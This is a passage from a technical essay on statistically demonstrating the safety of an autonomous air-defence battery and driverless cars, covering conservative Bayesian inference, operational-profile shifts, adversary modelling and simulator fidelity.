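A prior belief can shorten the test, but a complete prior requires the assessor to say how likely every possible failure rate is. Few people have evidence for that much detail, so they often choose a mathematically convenient curve. With few or no failures in the data, the answer depends heavily on that choice. *Conservative Bayesian inference* avoids the problem by asking the assessor for much less. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply it to driverless cars. For the battery, it works like this:

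1. State the claim: the failure probability is at most 1 in 100,000.
2. Write down only the beliefs that the evidence supports. Suppose the assessor is 90% confident that the battery meets its design target of 1 failure in 10 million demands, which is a hundred times stricter than the requirement. The assessor says nothing about how the other 10% is distributed.
3. Take the set of all priors that agree with this statement. There are infinitely many of these *admissible priors*.
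4. Update each of them with the test results. Each gives a posterior confidence in the claim.
5. Report the lowest of these confidences.

Nobody has to go through the priors one by one. Zhao and colleagues proved that the lowest confidence comes from a prior with only two possible failure rates. After a clean run, the worst case for the battery puts the favourable 90% at exactly 1 in 10 million, the highest rate the belief allows, which makes the clean run as unlikely as possible for a good battery. The other 10% goes just above 1 in 100,000, where a bad battery has the best chance of passing. After n clean demands, the lowest confidence is

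0.9 × (1 − 10⁻⁷)ⁿ / [0.9 × (1 − 10⁻⁷)ⁿ + 0.1 × (1 − 10⁻⁵)ⁿ].

With n = 300, this is 90.03%. The live trials have moved the assessor by three hundredths of a percentage point. Reaching 95% takes about 75,000 clean demands, a quarter of what the rule of three requires. If the assessor starts with only 10% confidence in the design target, it takes about 520,000. The figures for cars follow the same pattern, with a design target a hundred times better than human drivers:

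| Method | Clean demands for the battery | Clean miles for cars |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-failure bound | 300,000 | 275 million |
| Conservative Bayesian, 90% prior confidence | 75,000 | 69 million |
| Conservative Bayesian, 10% prior confidence | 520,000 | 476 million |

All the rows are for 95% confidence. In the first row, this means that a battery whose failure rate was over the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of passing the test. In the other two, it means that the claim is at least 95% probable, given what the assessor believed beforehand.

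The method cannot support a bound below the design target, however long the system runs without failure, because the assessor offered no belief about lower rates. It also loses its advantage over the classical method once failures occur. In an example from Zhao and colleagues with 43 deaths, it needed 79 billion miles to support a claim for which the classical method needed 5 billion.

No single worst-case prior is safe for every purpose. When Zhao and colleagues used the prior that is worst for the *average* failure rate to calculate confidence in an upper bound, the result was too optimistic. Salako and Muhammad (2025) state more generally, in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, that a prior is conservative only for a particular claim, set of beliefs, body of data and statistical model.

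### What the count assumes

All these numbers depend on the assumptions that the trials are independent, that they come from the same operational profile as future use, and that the software stays the same. In a message quoted in Jones's mailing-list post *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), Strigini defends Kalra and Paddock's conclusion as right if driving without accidents is the only evidence and neither the system nor its use changes.

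Trials can easily fail to be independent. Suppose the 300 live trials took place on 30 days, with ten passes a day by the same drone in the same weather. If the battery would handle either all ten of a day's passes correctly or none of them, the programme has 30 independent results instead of 300, and the upper bound rises from 1 in 100 to nearly 1 in 10.

In practice, the assessor doesn't know whether the tr results are linked. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, extended conservative Bayesian inference to account for this uncertainty. Their model has two unknowns, the overall failure probability and the probability that one failure is followed directly by another. The trials are independent if the two are equal, and failures cluster if the second is higher. In one example, software passed 100,000 tests without a failure. An assessor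 who was sure the tests were independent could claim with 99% confidence that the software failed on no more than 47 demands in a million. An assessor who saw a 0.35% chance of clustering could claim only that it failed on no more than 1 demand in 10.

Additional failure-free tests can eventually lower the assessor's worst-case confidence. A battery that fails independently on 1 demand in 100,000 has a 5% chance of completing 300,000 demands without failure, and that chance keeps falling as the test continues. A battery that fails on 1 demand in 10 has a 90% chance of a clean run of any length if every result in the test repeats the first. A longer clean run is therefore stronger evidence for the second explanation over the first, and the worst-case confidence eventually starts to fall. Something close to the second case could occur in practice if a scenario generator happened to produce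 only easy cases or if scoring software overlooked failures.

Salako and Zhao found two ways to avoid this problem. If the software may be free of faults, that would also explain any number of clean tests, so more of them never reduce confidence. Confidence still levels off below certainty, because a defective test could produce the same results. Isolated failures also help in the long run, because they rule out the possibility that every result repeats the first. However, each failure greatly increases the number of clean tests the assessor needs afterwards.

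A shift in the operational profile, such as a tenfold rise in dead transponders, can make the estimated failure rate wrong without appearing in the trial record, however carefully the programme ran its tests.

### After a software change

Suppose the engineers repair the battery's known fault by making it slower to fire on steeply descending aircraft. All 300 live trials used the old version, so for the strict zero-failure bound, the count of failure-free trials goes back to zero.

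Even a change to a few lines out of a million can have a large effect. The repair might disturb how the battery tracks helicopters, for example. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993 that there is no limit to the harm a bad repair can do, and that in some large systems the expected benefit of another repair eventually fell to zero. A good record of earlier updates doesn't show that the latest one is safe. As Zhao and colleagues argue, a failure rate can fall over many versions and then rise sharply in the latest one, and a statistical model fitted to the trend would not show the rise until the new version had started to fail.

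The assessor can still carry some evidence over by stating how likely it is that the new version is no worse than the old one. Zhao and colleagues extended their method to do this. The assessor's beliefs now concern both failure rates, and the method again looks for the least favourable prior that agrees with them. Suppose the old battery had passed the 75,000 clean demands that give 95% confidence with a 90% prior. Their formula then gives the number of further clean demands that the new version needs for the same claim:

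| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further clean demands for the battery | Further clean miles in the car example |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 99% | about 21,000 | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 190,000 | about 170 million |

With one percentage point of doubt about how the new version compares with the old, the new version needs more than a quarter of the original testing. With 80% confidence in the comparison, it needs more testing than the old version did, because the assessor started with a 90% prior belief that the old version met its design target but has only the comparison for the new one. An assessor who can defend a 90% belief in the new version directly would do better to start again from that.

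Beyond a certain point, more failure-free demands on the old version also increase the amount of testing the new one needs. A very long run without failures makes it more plausible that the old version was almost perfect. If it was, the update could have raised the battery's failure rate above the limit without contradicting anything the assessor has seen.

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) lists later work by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues that extends such arguments. A 2024 result also uses the assessor's prior confidence that the software has no faults, which helps when there is little data on the new version. All these methods work only if someone can justify a figure like 99%. Running the old and new versions on the same simulated demands would be a sensible start, since it would at least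 show whether the new one fails anywhere the old one did not, though only in situations the simulator includes.

### Failure records without the details

Salako and Muhammad examine what happens when failure records lack detail. They consider a monitor in a driverless car that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. The monitor can raise a false alarm or miss a danger, but some logs record only that an error occurred. The assessor starts 90% confident that the monitor meets a very strict accuracy target. After a long run without errors, the assessor is 95% confident in some upper bound on the error rate, and then the monitor makes one error. Salako and Muhammad calculate how many more correct decisions the monitor must make to bring that confidence back to 95%.

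Knowing the type of error makes a difference only after the monitor has made one. In one case, the monitor made about 900 billion correct decisions before its error. To regain the lost confidence, an assessor who knew the type of error needed about 10 trillion more correct decisions, while one who didn't know it needed about a thousandth as many. These numbers assume a very small minimum rate for each of the two kinds of error. If an assessor who knows the type can set a minimum only for the combined rate, no number of correct decisions will restore the lost confidence.

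Both assessors use the least favourable prior that their beliefs allow. But the one who knows that the error was a missed danger can suppose that a good monitor would almost never miss one, and that nearly all of its rare errors would be false alarms. A single miss is then strong evidence that the monitor isn't good. The less informed assessor, whose log records only "error", can't make that argument, so the error looks like one that a good monitor might make. The result is guaranteed to be conservative only for the data used in the calculation. Salako and Muhammad propose calculating the confidence for every possible combination of error types and reporting the lowest.

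The mathematics would be the same for wrongful engagements of civil and military aircraft. If a battery's log didn't separate them, the battery could therefore return to service too soon after an accident, even if the analysts tried to be cautious. The calculation also assumes that every label in the log is correct and that the software has not changed.

### Cheap trials, prior evidence and a simple safety channel

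Simulation makes it practical to run many more trials. A million simulated demands without a failure give an upper bound on the failure rate of 3 in a million, well within the requirement. The programme could accept up to four failures, which give a bound of 9.2 in a million, but not five, which give 10.5. A battery whose only fault is the unrepaired transponder fault would pass this test 44% of the time, and it should pass, because its failure rate of 5 in a million is within the limit.

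The bound, however, is for the simulated battery under the assumed profile. It is evidence about the real battery only as far as the programme can measure the simulator's error, which requires live trials. Littlewood and Strigini observed in 2011 that cheap computing had removed much of the old limit on the number of tests, and that the main doubts were now about the test equipment and the *oracle*, the program or person that decides whether each run was a failure. If the oracle misses half of all failures at random, a million runs with no recorded failures give a bound of 6 in a million instead of 3. The test gives no bound on any kind of failure that the oracle always misses.

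Prior evidence is a better answer when someone can defend it. A 90% prior belief that the design target has been met cuts the battery's test by three quarters. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing that belief on how often similar systems, developed and checked in a similar way, turned out to be as good as their developers believed. Littlewood and Strigini calculated in 1993 that if all n of a developer's previous products met their targets and the assessor knows nothing else, the probability that the next one will is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes out of eight would therefore justify a 90% belief.

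Those eight successes would be hard to establish for the battery. By the rule of three, showing that even one earlier battery met a target of 1 in 10 million requires 30 million failure-free demands. The new battery also has to resemble the old ones in relevant ways, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are. Prior evidence probably helps most when it concerns something small enough to check in full.

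This is the case for a separate safety channel. Suppose the designers add a small program, without machine learning, that can veto a launch but never order one. It blocks fire on any aircraft that is inside a civil air corridor or that the radar has tracked from a friendly runway. The battery then fires wrongly only if the main software makes an error and the channel fails to stop it:

P(wrongful engagement) = P(main software errs) × P(channel misses the error, given that the main software errs).

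If the first factor is at most 1 in 1,000 and the second at most 1 in 100, their product meets the requirement. The first bound takes 3,000 failure-free trials by the rule of three, and the second takes 300. If each bound has 95% confidence, both hold together with at least 90% confidence. The total is 3,300 trials instead of 300,000, but with slightly lower confidence.

Engineers may also be able to verify a simple channel by conventional methods, which Zhao and colleagues regard as a possible basis for strong prior beliefs. The channel may also be free of faults, in which case, by Salako and Zhao's result, further failure-free tests cannot reduce confidence in it. It can stay the same when the main software changes, although an update may introduce new kinds of error for it to catch. The nuclear industry has long relied on separate protection. British guidelines that Littlewood and Strigini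 cited in 1993 did not let anyone assume a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 per demand for safety-critical software, so a plant that needed a lower probability had to have additional safety mechanisms.

The second factor is the weak point, because the channel's 300 tests have to be a fair sample of the cases in which the main software errs, and ordinary traffic contains very few of those. A search program can supply examples, but only from the failing classes it has found. The assessor also cannot multiply by a miss rate measured on ordinary traffic, because that assumes the two programs fail independently. Butler and Finelli argued that no feasible experiment could justify this assumption at very low failure rates. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task. Combining the programs improved reliability, but by much less than independence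 would predict, partly because some inputs are hard for every program.

An airliner in a steep descent with a dead transponder is a hard case of this kind. If it has also left its corridor and the radar first detected it in mid-flight, none of the channel's rules would block the launch. If all the main software's errors were like this one, the channel would stop none of them, and the bound on the whole battery would still be 1 in 1,000. Adding rules to the channel would cover more of these cases, but would also make it harder to verify and give attackers more ways to pass as friendly traffic.

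## How the assumed mix of wartime scenarios determines the failure rate

Every rate and bound so far assumes that the test traffic resembles the traffic the battery will meet in war. To see how much depends on this, divide the traffic into classes. If class i makes up a share fᵢ of all demands, and the battery wrongly fires on a fraction θᵢ of the aircraft in it, the overall failure probability is

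θ = f₁θ₁ + f₂θ₂ + … + fₙθₙ.

Zhao and colleagues use the same sum for driverless cars. A simulator can supply each θᵢ, but the frequencies fᵢ depend on who is flying in the war, what has broken and what the enemy is doing.

Take the aircraft with dead transponders in steep descents, and assume for simplicity that the battery never fails on anything else. At 1 demand in 10,000, they contribute 5 wrongful engagements per million. If they make up 1 demand in 500 instead, the rate is

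1/500 × 5/100 = 1/10,000.

This is twenty times the earlier rate and ten times the limit, even though the weapon is unchanged. The expected number of wrongful engagements per campaign rises from 0.1 to 2.

| Share of the failing class | Failures per million demands | Expected failures per campaign | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 5 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 10 | 0.2 | 18% |
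| 1 in 1,000 | 50 | 1 | 63% |
| 1 in 500 | 100 | 2 | 86% |

The battery reaches its limit at a share of 1 in 5,000. It complies if a campaign brings four of these aircraft on average, but not if it brings five.

The 5% is also an average that depends on the mix of dives in the class. In the earlier search, the battery fired on half of the steepest dives, which made up a tenth of the class, and on none of the others. If pilots under fire dive more steeply, so that the steepest dives make up half of the class, the battery will fire on 25% of the class. With the class at 1 demand in 500, that means ten expected wrongful engagements per campaign. Narrower classes reduce this problem, but the frequency of each must be estimated separately, from less data.

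A hidden mix can even reverse a comparison. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, give an invented record in which attacks of type A succeeded 46% of the time and attacks of type B only 11%. Yet B worked better for both groups of attackers. Elite attackers succeeded 50% of the time with A and 91% with B, and ordinary attackers 5% and 10%. A had the higher overall rate because elite attackers carried out most of the A attacks and ordinary attackers most of the B attacks. A defender who sees only the totals will strengthen the defences against A and push both groups towards B. A buyer comparing two batteries with records from different theatres could make the same mistake.

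### Where the frequencies come from

Planners have no traffic records for a war that has not happened, so anyone writing an operational profile for the battery has to start from judgement and from its requirements and concepts of operations. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes such documents as often incomplete, inconsistent or poorly defined, and lists this among the main difficulties of testing autonomous systems.

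The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) reviews the sources available for assessing nuclear risks, where data are even scarcer. Intelligence agencies estimate what an adversary wants and can do, but analysts may accept biased or incomplete estimates without question. War games help identify possible threats but not their probabilities. If pilots switch off their transponders in three games out of ten, planners learn that commanders might order this, but the 30% reflects the players and the rules, not how often it would happen in war. Realistic exercises with opposing forces are rare because they are expensive and disruptive.

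That leaves expert judgement, which has known biases. In one experiment that the review describes, people's estimates of the probability of dying from an unnatural cause were about 70% higher when they judged accidents, homicides and other causes separately and added them up. An expert on the battery might likewise give a higher total when estimating battle damage, electrical faults and deliberate radio silence separately than when estimating "dead transponders" as a whole. Experts are also overconfident. In another study, the true value fell outside their 98% ranges 41% of the time, and 23% of the time after a round of feedback.

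Roger Cooke's method addresses this by testing the experts on questions with known answers and giving more weight to those who do well, which often leaves some experts with no weight at all. In most studies that compared the two, this produced better-calibrated answers than equal weights. For the battery, the test questions could concern past exercises, such as what share of returning aircraft had faulty transponders. Experts who answer these well may not be as accurate about a war against a new opponent, and the National Academies raise the same doubt about nuclear war.

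Since the frequencies are so uncertain, the programme should calculate the failure rate for several profiles:

1. Estimate the firing rate θᵢ in each class from simulated demands.
2. Write down a few profiles that represent different views of the war.
3. Work out the sum for each profile, which takes no new simulator runs.
4. Find the frequency at which the battery crosses its limit, and ask how plausible that frequency is.

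Runs from an importance sampler can also be reweighted for each profile. If one class's share of the mix grows slightly and the other classes shrink in proportion, the failure rate changes by the increase in share times the difference between the firing rate in that class and the rate elsewhere. The number of ordinary airliners could therefore double with almost no effect on the failure rate. Rare classes with high firing rates deserve most of the analysts' attention. *Thoughts on Higher-Level Adversary Modeling*, which RAND reprinted in a volume on modelling adversaries, recommends using very simple models of the opponent to compare best-estimate, best-case and worst-case outcomes.

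No published study seems to have varied the threat mix for an autonomous weapon and measured the effect on its failure rate. The twentyfold rise in the example is therefore only a calculation, and nobody knows how large such shifts usually are.

### The worst mix within a set distance

A sensitivity analysis covers only the profiles that somebody wrote down. A *distributionally robust bound* covers every profile within a set distance of the assumed one and takes the highest failure rate among them. A common measure of distance is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. For an assumed profile P and an alternative Q, Birrell, Dupuis and colleagues (2019), in *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events*, write it as

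R(Q‖P) = E_Q[ln(dQ/dP)].

The distance of Q from P is the average, over situations drawn from Q, of the logarithm of how many times as likely each situation is under Q as under P. It is measured in *nats* because the logarithm is natural. Identical profiles have a distance of zero. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) calls the set of all profiles within a given distance an ambiguity set.

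Nobody has to search through this set. For a single event, such as a wrongful engagement, the worst case depends only on the event's probability under the assumed profile, an earlier result that Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences*, review. If that probability is p and the permitted distance is r, the worst case is the largest q for which

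q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)] ≤ r.

For the battery, p is 5 in a million and q is 100 in a million. The first term is then about 0.0003 and the second about −0.0001, so the distance is about 0.0002 nats. A bound that allows for a distance this small must therefore also allow for the twentyfold rise from p to q.

The distance is so small because the worst profile raises the frequency of only the aircraft that the battery fires on and leaves everything else almost unchanged. Raising the frequency of the whole class from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500, including the 95% that the battery does not fire on, gives a larger distance, about 0.004 nats.

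The divergence also determines how soon anyone could notice the shift. It is the average amount by which one observation from the new mix raises the log-odds in favour of that mix. Going from even odds to 20 to 1 requires an increase of ln 20, or about 3 nats, which takes about 3/r observations when the divergence is r.

| Permitted distance in nats | Worst failure rate per million | Demands needed for 20-to-1 evidence |
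|---|---|---|
| 0.000002 | 10 | 1,500,000 |
| 0.0002 | 100 | 15,000 |
| 0.001 | 320 | 3,000 |
| 0.01 | 2,000 | 300 |

For the twentyfold rise, 15,000 demands are three quarters of a campaign, and by then the battery would have fired on 1.5 friendly aircraft on average. If operators also record every dead transponder and steep descent, they can look for the 0.004-nat change in the class as a whole. That takes about 730 demands, during which the expected number of wrongful engagements is only 0.07. Keeping such a record takes little effort and is probably the most useful precaution against a changing mix, but it works only for failing classes that somebody has already found.

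A robust bound can be much higher than the bound from a long test alone. Suppose the engineers repair the fault and the new version passes a million simulated demands without a failure, which gives an upper bound of 3 in a million. Allowing for a shift of 0.0002 nats raises this to about 84 in a million, more than eight times the limit.

Whether the battery passes therefore depends on the permitted distance, which peacetime data can't supply. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025), a paper about checking systems while they operate, notes that the distance is often unknown beforehand and treats it as a setting that makes the check more cautious. An assessor who chose 0.000002 nats could pass the unrepaired battery, and one who chose 0.0002 would fail it. Few people have an intuition for which value is more realistic, so it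 seems better to convert the distance back to frequencies and ask whether twenty times as many such aircraft is plausible.

Birrell and colleagues consider the Kullback–Leibler divergence too weak a constraint for rare events, since it restricts only the average of the log-ratio. They use Rényi divergences instead, which penalise large increases in probability more heavily. They illustrate the shortage of data with 124 failure times of lithium-ion cells, very few of which lie at the extremes. In this example, a 400-fold rise in the failure rate corresponds to a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.01 nats and a Rényi divergence of order 2 of about 0.29. Analysts can therefore permit moderate rises and exclude extreme ones, but they have to decide where to set the limit.

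With all these measures, if the assumed profile gives a condition zero probability, so does every other profile in the set, which leaves out any scenario type that nobody listed. A *Wasserstein* distance instead measures how far probability has to move between scenarios to turn one profile into another, so a set defined by it can include a dive slightly steeper than any in the assumed profile. *Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties* (2026) uses a set of this kind to derive a worst-case failure probability for autonomous robots. A condition unlike any in the assumed profile is still far away by this measure.

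### An opponent who chooses the conditions

An enemy can also change the mix deliberately. If it learns that the battery fires on steeply descending aircraft with dead transponders, it can create more of them. Jamming could make a working transponder look dead, and a missile fired at a returning aircraft gives its pilot a reason to dive. The frequency of such aircraft in peacetime does not indicate how often an enemy will create them.

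Suppose that the enemy can impose the condition on a share s of all demands. The failure probability becomes

(1 − s) × 5/1,000,000 + s × 5/100.

If s is 1 in 1,000, this is about 55 in a million. The battery reaches its limit when s is about 1 in 10,000, or two aircraft per campaign. If the enemy can also force the steepest dives, on which the battery fires half the time, one aircraft every five campaigns is enough to reach the limit. The result depends on how often the battery fires under the condition and how many aircraft the enemy can subject to it. An enemy who captures a battery, or builds a good copy of its software, could find such conditions with the same search programs that the testers use.

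The dispute over how to handle this comes mostly from research on terrorism. After the 2001 attacks, American agencies often scored risks as threat times vulnerability times consequence, where "threat" is the probability of an attack. The first two factors correspond to the frequency and the firing rate in the battery's formula. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, objected that the numbers are subjective and ambiguous, that the formula ignores correlations between them, and that it can't show how best to divide a defence budget. He also argued that direct estimates of what an intelligent opponent will do can be wrong if they aren't based on a model of how the opponent pursues its goals.

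In the battery example, correlation between the firing rate and the frequency of the failing class raises the average failure rate. Suppose the firing rate on that class is either 1% or 9%, and its frequency is either 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 500, each with even odds. If the two are independent, multiplying their averages gives about 53 failures per million. If the enemy creates the condition only when the battery is weak against it, the high values occur together, as do the low values, and the average is about 91 per million.

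Brown and Cox add that an estimate can change what it is meant to predict. If an attacker knows how the defender has ranked five possible attacks by likelihood and avoids the top two and the bottom two, the attacks ranked most likely never happen. If the attacker instead trusts the defender's judgement of what would succeed, they will choose the top-ranked attack, and a random ranking would have predicted their choice just as well.

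Secrecy doesn't remove the problem, because the attacker can do research too. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B a 60% chance. A defender who relies on these figures expects B and spends the whole budget defending against it. But if the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work, it will switch to A in the 40% of cases where B would fail. Defending only against B then saves an expected 540,000 lives, while splitting the budget between the two saves 576,000. Brown and Cox recommend considering every set of attack probabilities that could result from what the attacker might know, and choosing the defence whose largest expected loss across them is smallest.

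The most prominent case was an assessment of 28 biological agents that the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed in 2006. Experts estimated probabilities for each step of an attack, including the terrorists' own decisions. In *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), a National Research Council committee said that representing those decisions only as random variables was a fundamental problem. The probabilities were based on past events, but terrorists plan ahead and adjust to any weakness they see. The committee said the probability of an adversary's choice should be "an output of analysis, not an input", and advised against using the assessment for decisions until DHS had corrected it.

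*Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008), written by members of the committee, uses the attacks of 11 September 2001 as an illustration. Experts would have given small probabilities to the choice of the World Trade Center as a target and of aircraft as weapons, and multiplying these would have made the risk look insignificant. The example counts against probabilities that ignore what the attacker would gain. It is a weaker objection to multiplying probabilities in general, because any one detailed scenario is improbable and a sound assessment adds up all of them.

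### Modelling the opponent's choice

Cox and the committee proposed models in which the opponent also makes decisions. In a two-level model, the defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then picks the defence with the least bad outcome. One of the committee's three proposals adds a third level, in which the defender reacts to the attack with the resources its earlier investments made available.

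Suppose the battery's programme has to choose between the existing software setting, A, and an alternative, B. Setting B fires less often on the diving aircraft but sometimes fires on friendly jets that return low and fast. The enemy can impose either condition on 1 demand in 1,000.

| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Fires on dead-transponder dives (1 demand in 10,000) | 5% | 0.5% |
| Fires on low, fast returns (1 demand in 500) | 0% | 0.5% |
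| Failures per million under the assumed profile | 5 | 10.5 |
| Failures per million after the enemy's best response | 55 | 15.5 |

Under the assumed profile, A meets the requirement and B narrowly misses it. Once the enemy responds, neither meets it, and A fails more than three times as often as B. Testing only with the assumed profile would have led to choosing A, the setting that is easier to exploit. Parnell reported in Newswise's *Risk analysts propose new ways to assess terrorist risk* that treating terrorists' decisions as chance events can similarly change the ranking of risks and may understate them.

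DHS (2008) defended its approach in a *Technical Review* of the committee's draft. It said that intelligence analysts had discussed the terrorists' aims and decision-making before estimating the probabilities, so the estimates already allowed for an intelligent adversary. DHS also cited a poll of risk analysts as showing that such probabilities were a reasonable input or, at worst, a matter of scientific debate. A simpler decision analysis that DHS ran in parallel agreed with 75–80% of its priorities.

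DHS objected mainly that the proposed models amount to worst-case planning, because they assume the attacker knows which choices will do the most harm. Even the US government can't always predict this. A realistic model would need data on how the attacker perceives the consequences, which DHS said did not exist.

This objection is strong for bioterrorism, where an attack has many difficult steps and its result is hard to foresee. It is weaker for the battery, because an opposing air force could watch which aircraft the battery shoots down and try the same condition again. The National Academies consider it more reasonable to assume consistent behaviour from states than from lone attackers. Still, the enemy may never learn of the fault, or may have better uses for its jammers, so the last row of the table is a warning rather than a forecast.

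The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. The committee objected to relying exclusively on elicited probabilities and recommended combining elicitation with decision models. *Defender‐Attacker Decision Tree Analysis to Combat Terrorism* (2016) describes one way to do this. Its method has the defender choose the best option but does not assume that the attacker will do the same. Instead, experts estimate the probability of each of the attacker's choices, given what the defender has done. For the battery, they would estimate how likely the enemy is to exploit diving aircraft under setting A and under setting B. This makes the enemy's response to the defence explicit without assuming that the enemy knows everything.

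The conditional probabilities are still judgements, and the evidence on their accuracy is mixed. Brown and Cox cite research in which experts predicted political and military events slightly less accurately than random guessing. The National Academies' later review found that some forecasters do much better than others and can be identified by their past performance. Even good estimates may not stay valid throughout a campaign. The National Research Council's committee expected a first terrorist attack to change every assumption in the assessment, and the first wrongful engagement could likewise change every assumption about the battery. The enemy would learn which condition triggers the failure, the operators might switch off the autonomous mode, and analysts would have to recalculate the expected number of failures for the rest of the campaign.

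## How far the simulator's error can be measured and bounded

Even with the right operational profile, a simulator can give the wrong failure rate, because simulated radar, aircraft and weather never behave exactly like real ones. The obvious check is to run the same mix of traffic in the simulator and on a test range, then compare the failure rates. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) split the difference between the two estimates into three parts. Let s be the true failure probability in the simulator and r the true one in reality, and let ŝ and r̂ be the estimates from a limited number of trials. Then

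ŝ − r̂ = (ŝ − s) + (s − r) + (r − r̂).

The first and last brackets are the sampling errors from the simulated runs and the live trials. The middle bracket is the simulation error, or the simulator's bias. More simulated runs shrink ŝ − s, and more live trials shrink r − r̂, but only improving the simulator reduces s − r.

Suppose again that, among aircraft with dead transponders in steep descents, the battery fires on 5% in the simulator and 10% in reality. A million simulated runs of this class would estimate the simulator's rate to within 0.04 percentage points, but that rate would still be half the real one.

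The programme can measure this error because it knows which aircraft to imitate. It can fly a drone with a dead transponder steeply towards a battery whose launcher is disconnected. In 300 such trials, the battery would try to fire about 30 times, giving a 95% interval of about 7% to 14%, which excludes the simulated 5%. A few hundred trials are enough because failures in this class are common. Failures in the rest of the traffic are rare or unknown, and the same number of trials would probably produce none.

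He, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, divide the simulation error further. They prove that the real failure rate is below a limit if the following sum is:

simulated rate + sampling error + error from the model of the system + error from the model of its environment.

For the battery, the model of the system covers its software and launcher, and the model of the environment covers radar echoes, weather and other aircraft, including how often each kind appears. A million simulated demands without a failure use up 3 of the 10 failures per million that the requirement allows, so the two model errors together must stay below 7 per million. He and his colleagues describe both errors as hard to calculate. They suggest proving the system safe in as many scenarios as possible, so that the errors matter only in the remaining scenarios.

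Establishing the limit of 7 per million on the simulator's error by counting failures in live trials takes more trials than proving the requirement without a simulator. If the simulated rate may be zero, showing that the real rate is no more than 7 per million higher takes about 430,000 live trials without a failure, compared with 300,000 to prove the requirement directly. A simulator therefore saves live trials only if some other kind of evidence limits its error.

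### A pass mark for simulators

Zhao and colleagues propose a test they call *risk estimation fidelity*. A simulator passes with tolerance ε and confidence 1 − α if

P(|ŝ − r̂| < ε) > 1 − α.

They illustrate it with invented numbers for a driverless car, counting near misses as failures. The car has 17 near misses in 500 scenarios on the road (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated scenarios (2.25%). The tolerance is 2 percentage points and the required confidence is 95%.

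The estimates differ by 1.15 points. The standard error is about 0.81 points for the road estimate and 0.33 for the simulated one, which combine to 0.88 for the difference. If the difference follows a normal distribution centred on the observed value, it has an 83% chance of lying within the tolerance, so the simulator fails. The example continues with more runs and then with a better simulator:

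| Simulator | Simulated scenarios | Near misses | Rate | Chance of being within 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2,000 | 45 | 2.25% | 83% |
| Original, more runs | 4,000 | 102 | 2.55% | 91% |
| Improved | 2,000 | 58 | 2.90% | just over 95% |

The second row makes extra runs look more useful than they are. Most of the rise to 91% happened because the simulated rate moved closer to the road rate. If the simulated rate had stayed at 2.25%, even an unlimited number of runs would have raised the chance only to about 85%, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 500 road scenarios.

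Once the improved simulator has passed, 50,000 further runs produce 1,415 near misses, which gives a 95% interval of 2.69% to 2.98% for the simulator's near-miss rate. The road data alone are compatible with a rate anywhere from about 1.8% to 5.0%, and the simulator passed by agreeing with those same data to within 2 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues therefore say that using the simulated results to assess the car requires further evidence that the simulator matches real operation.

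Their main caveat is that when failures are rare, a small live sample will usually contain none, so a simulator that also shows too few failures may pass. The battery is an extreme case. Suppose a million ordinary simulated demands produce five wrongful engagements, and the 300 live trials produce none. The estimates differ by only 5 in a million, and with no live failures, the usual formula gives the live estimate a standard error of zero. With a tolerance of 10 in a million, the simulator passes at almost 99% confidence. Yet a real battery far over the limit could easily have produced no failures in 300 live trials.

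The formula fails here because its normal approximation breaks down when failures are this rare, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. The zero-failure bound should be used instead, but it shows only that the real rate is at most 1 in 100. Failing the test is good evidence that the simulator is inaccurate or the live sample is unrepresentative, but passing it is weak evidence that the simulator is accurate. Zhao and colleagues want to use a Bayesian calculation to combine the test with evidence about the simulator's physical models and how carefully its developers built it, but they leave this to future work.

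A simulator can also match the real failure rate while producing different failures. A simulated battery might mistakenly fire on diving aircraft and the real one on helicopters, each 5 times in a million demands. The simulator's overall rate would be exactly right, but repairing the fault it revealed would not make the real battery safer.

### Pairing live trials with simulated ones

Live trials become more informative if engineers recreate each one in the simulator. They record the aircraft's path, the weather and the radar settings, run the same encounter in simulation, and compare the two results. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses such pairs to estimate a real-world average with *control variates*, a standard statistical technique.

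Let Fᵢ be the live result of encounter i and Gᵢ the simulated result of the same encounter. There are n such pairs, plus k encounters that engineers have only simulated, with results G′ⱼ. The estimate of the real average is

(1/n) × Σ(Fᵢ − βGᵢ) + (1/k) × Σ βG′ⱼ,

where β is a number that the analyst chooses. With β = 1, this is the average simulated result plus the average difference between live and simulated results in the pairs. In other words, it measures the simulation error on the pairs and corrects for it. The estimate is therefore right on average however poor the simulator is, but a poor simulator makes it less precise. *Prediction-powered inference* works in much the same way, with a machine-learning model's predictions in place of simulator results. Researchers have used it to reduce the number of human judgements needed to evaluate language models.

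With the best choice of β, the variance of the estimate is

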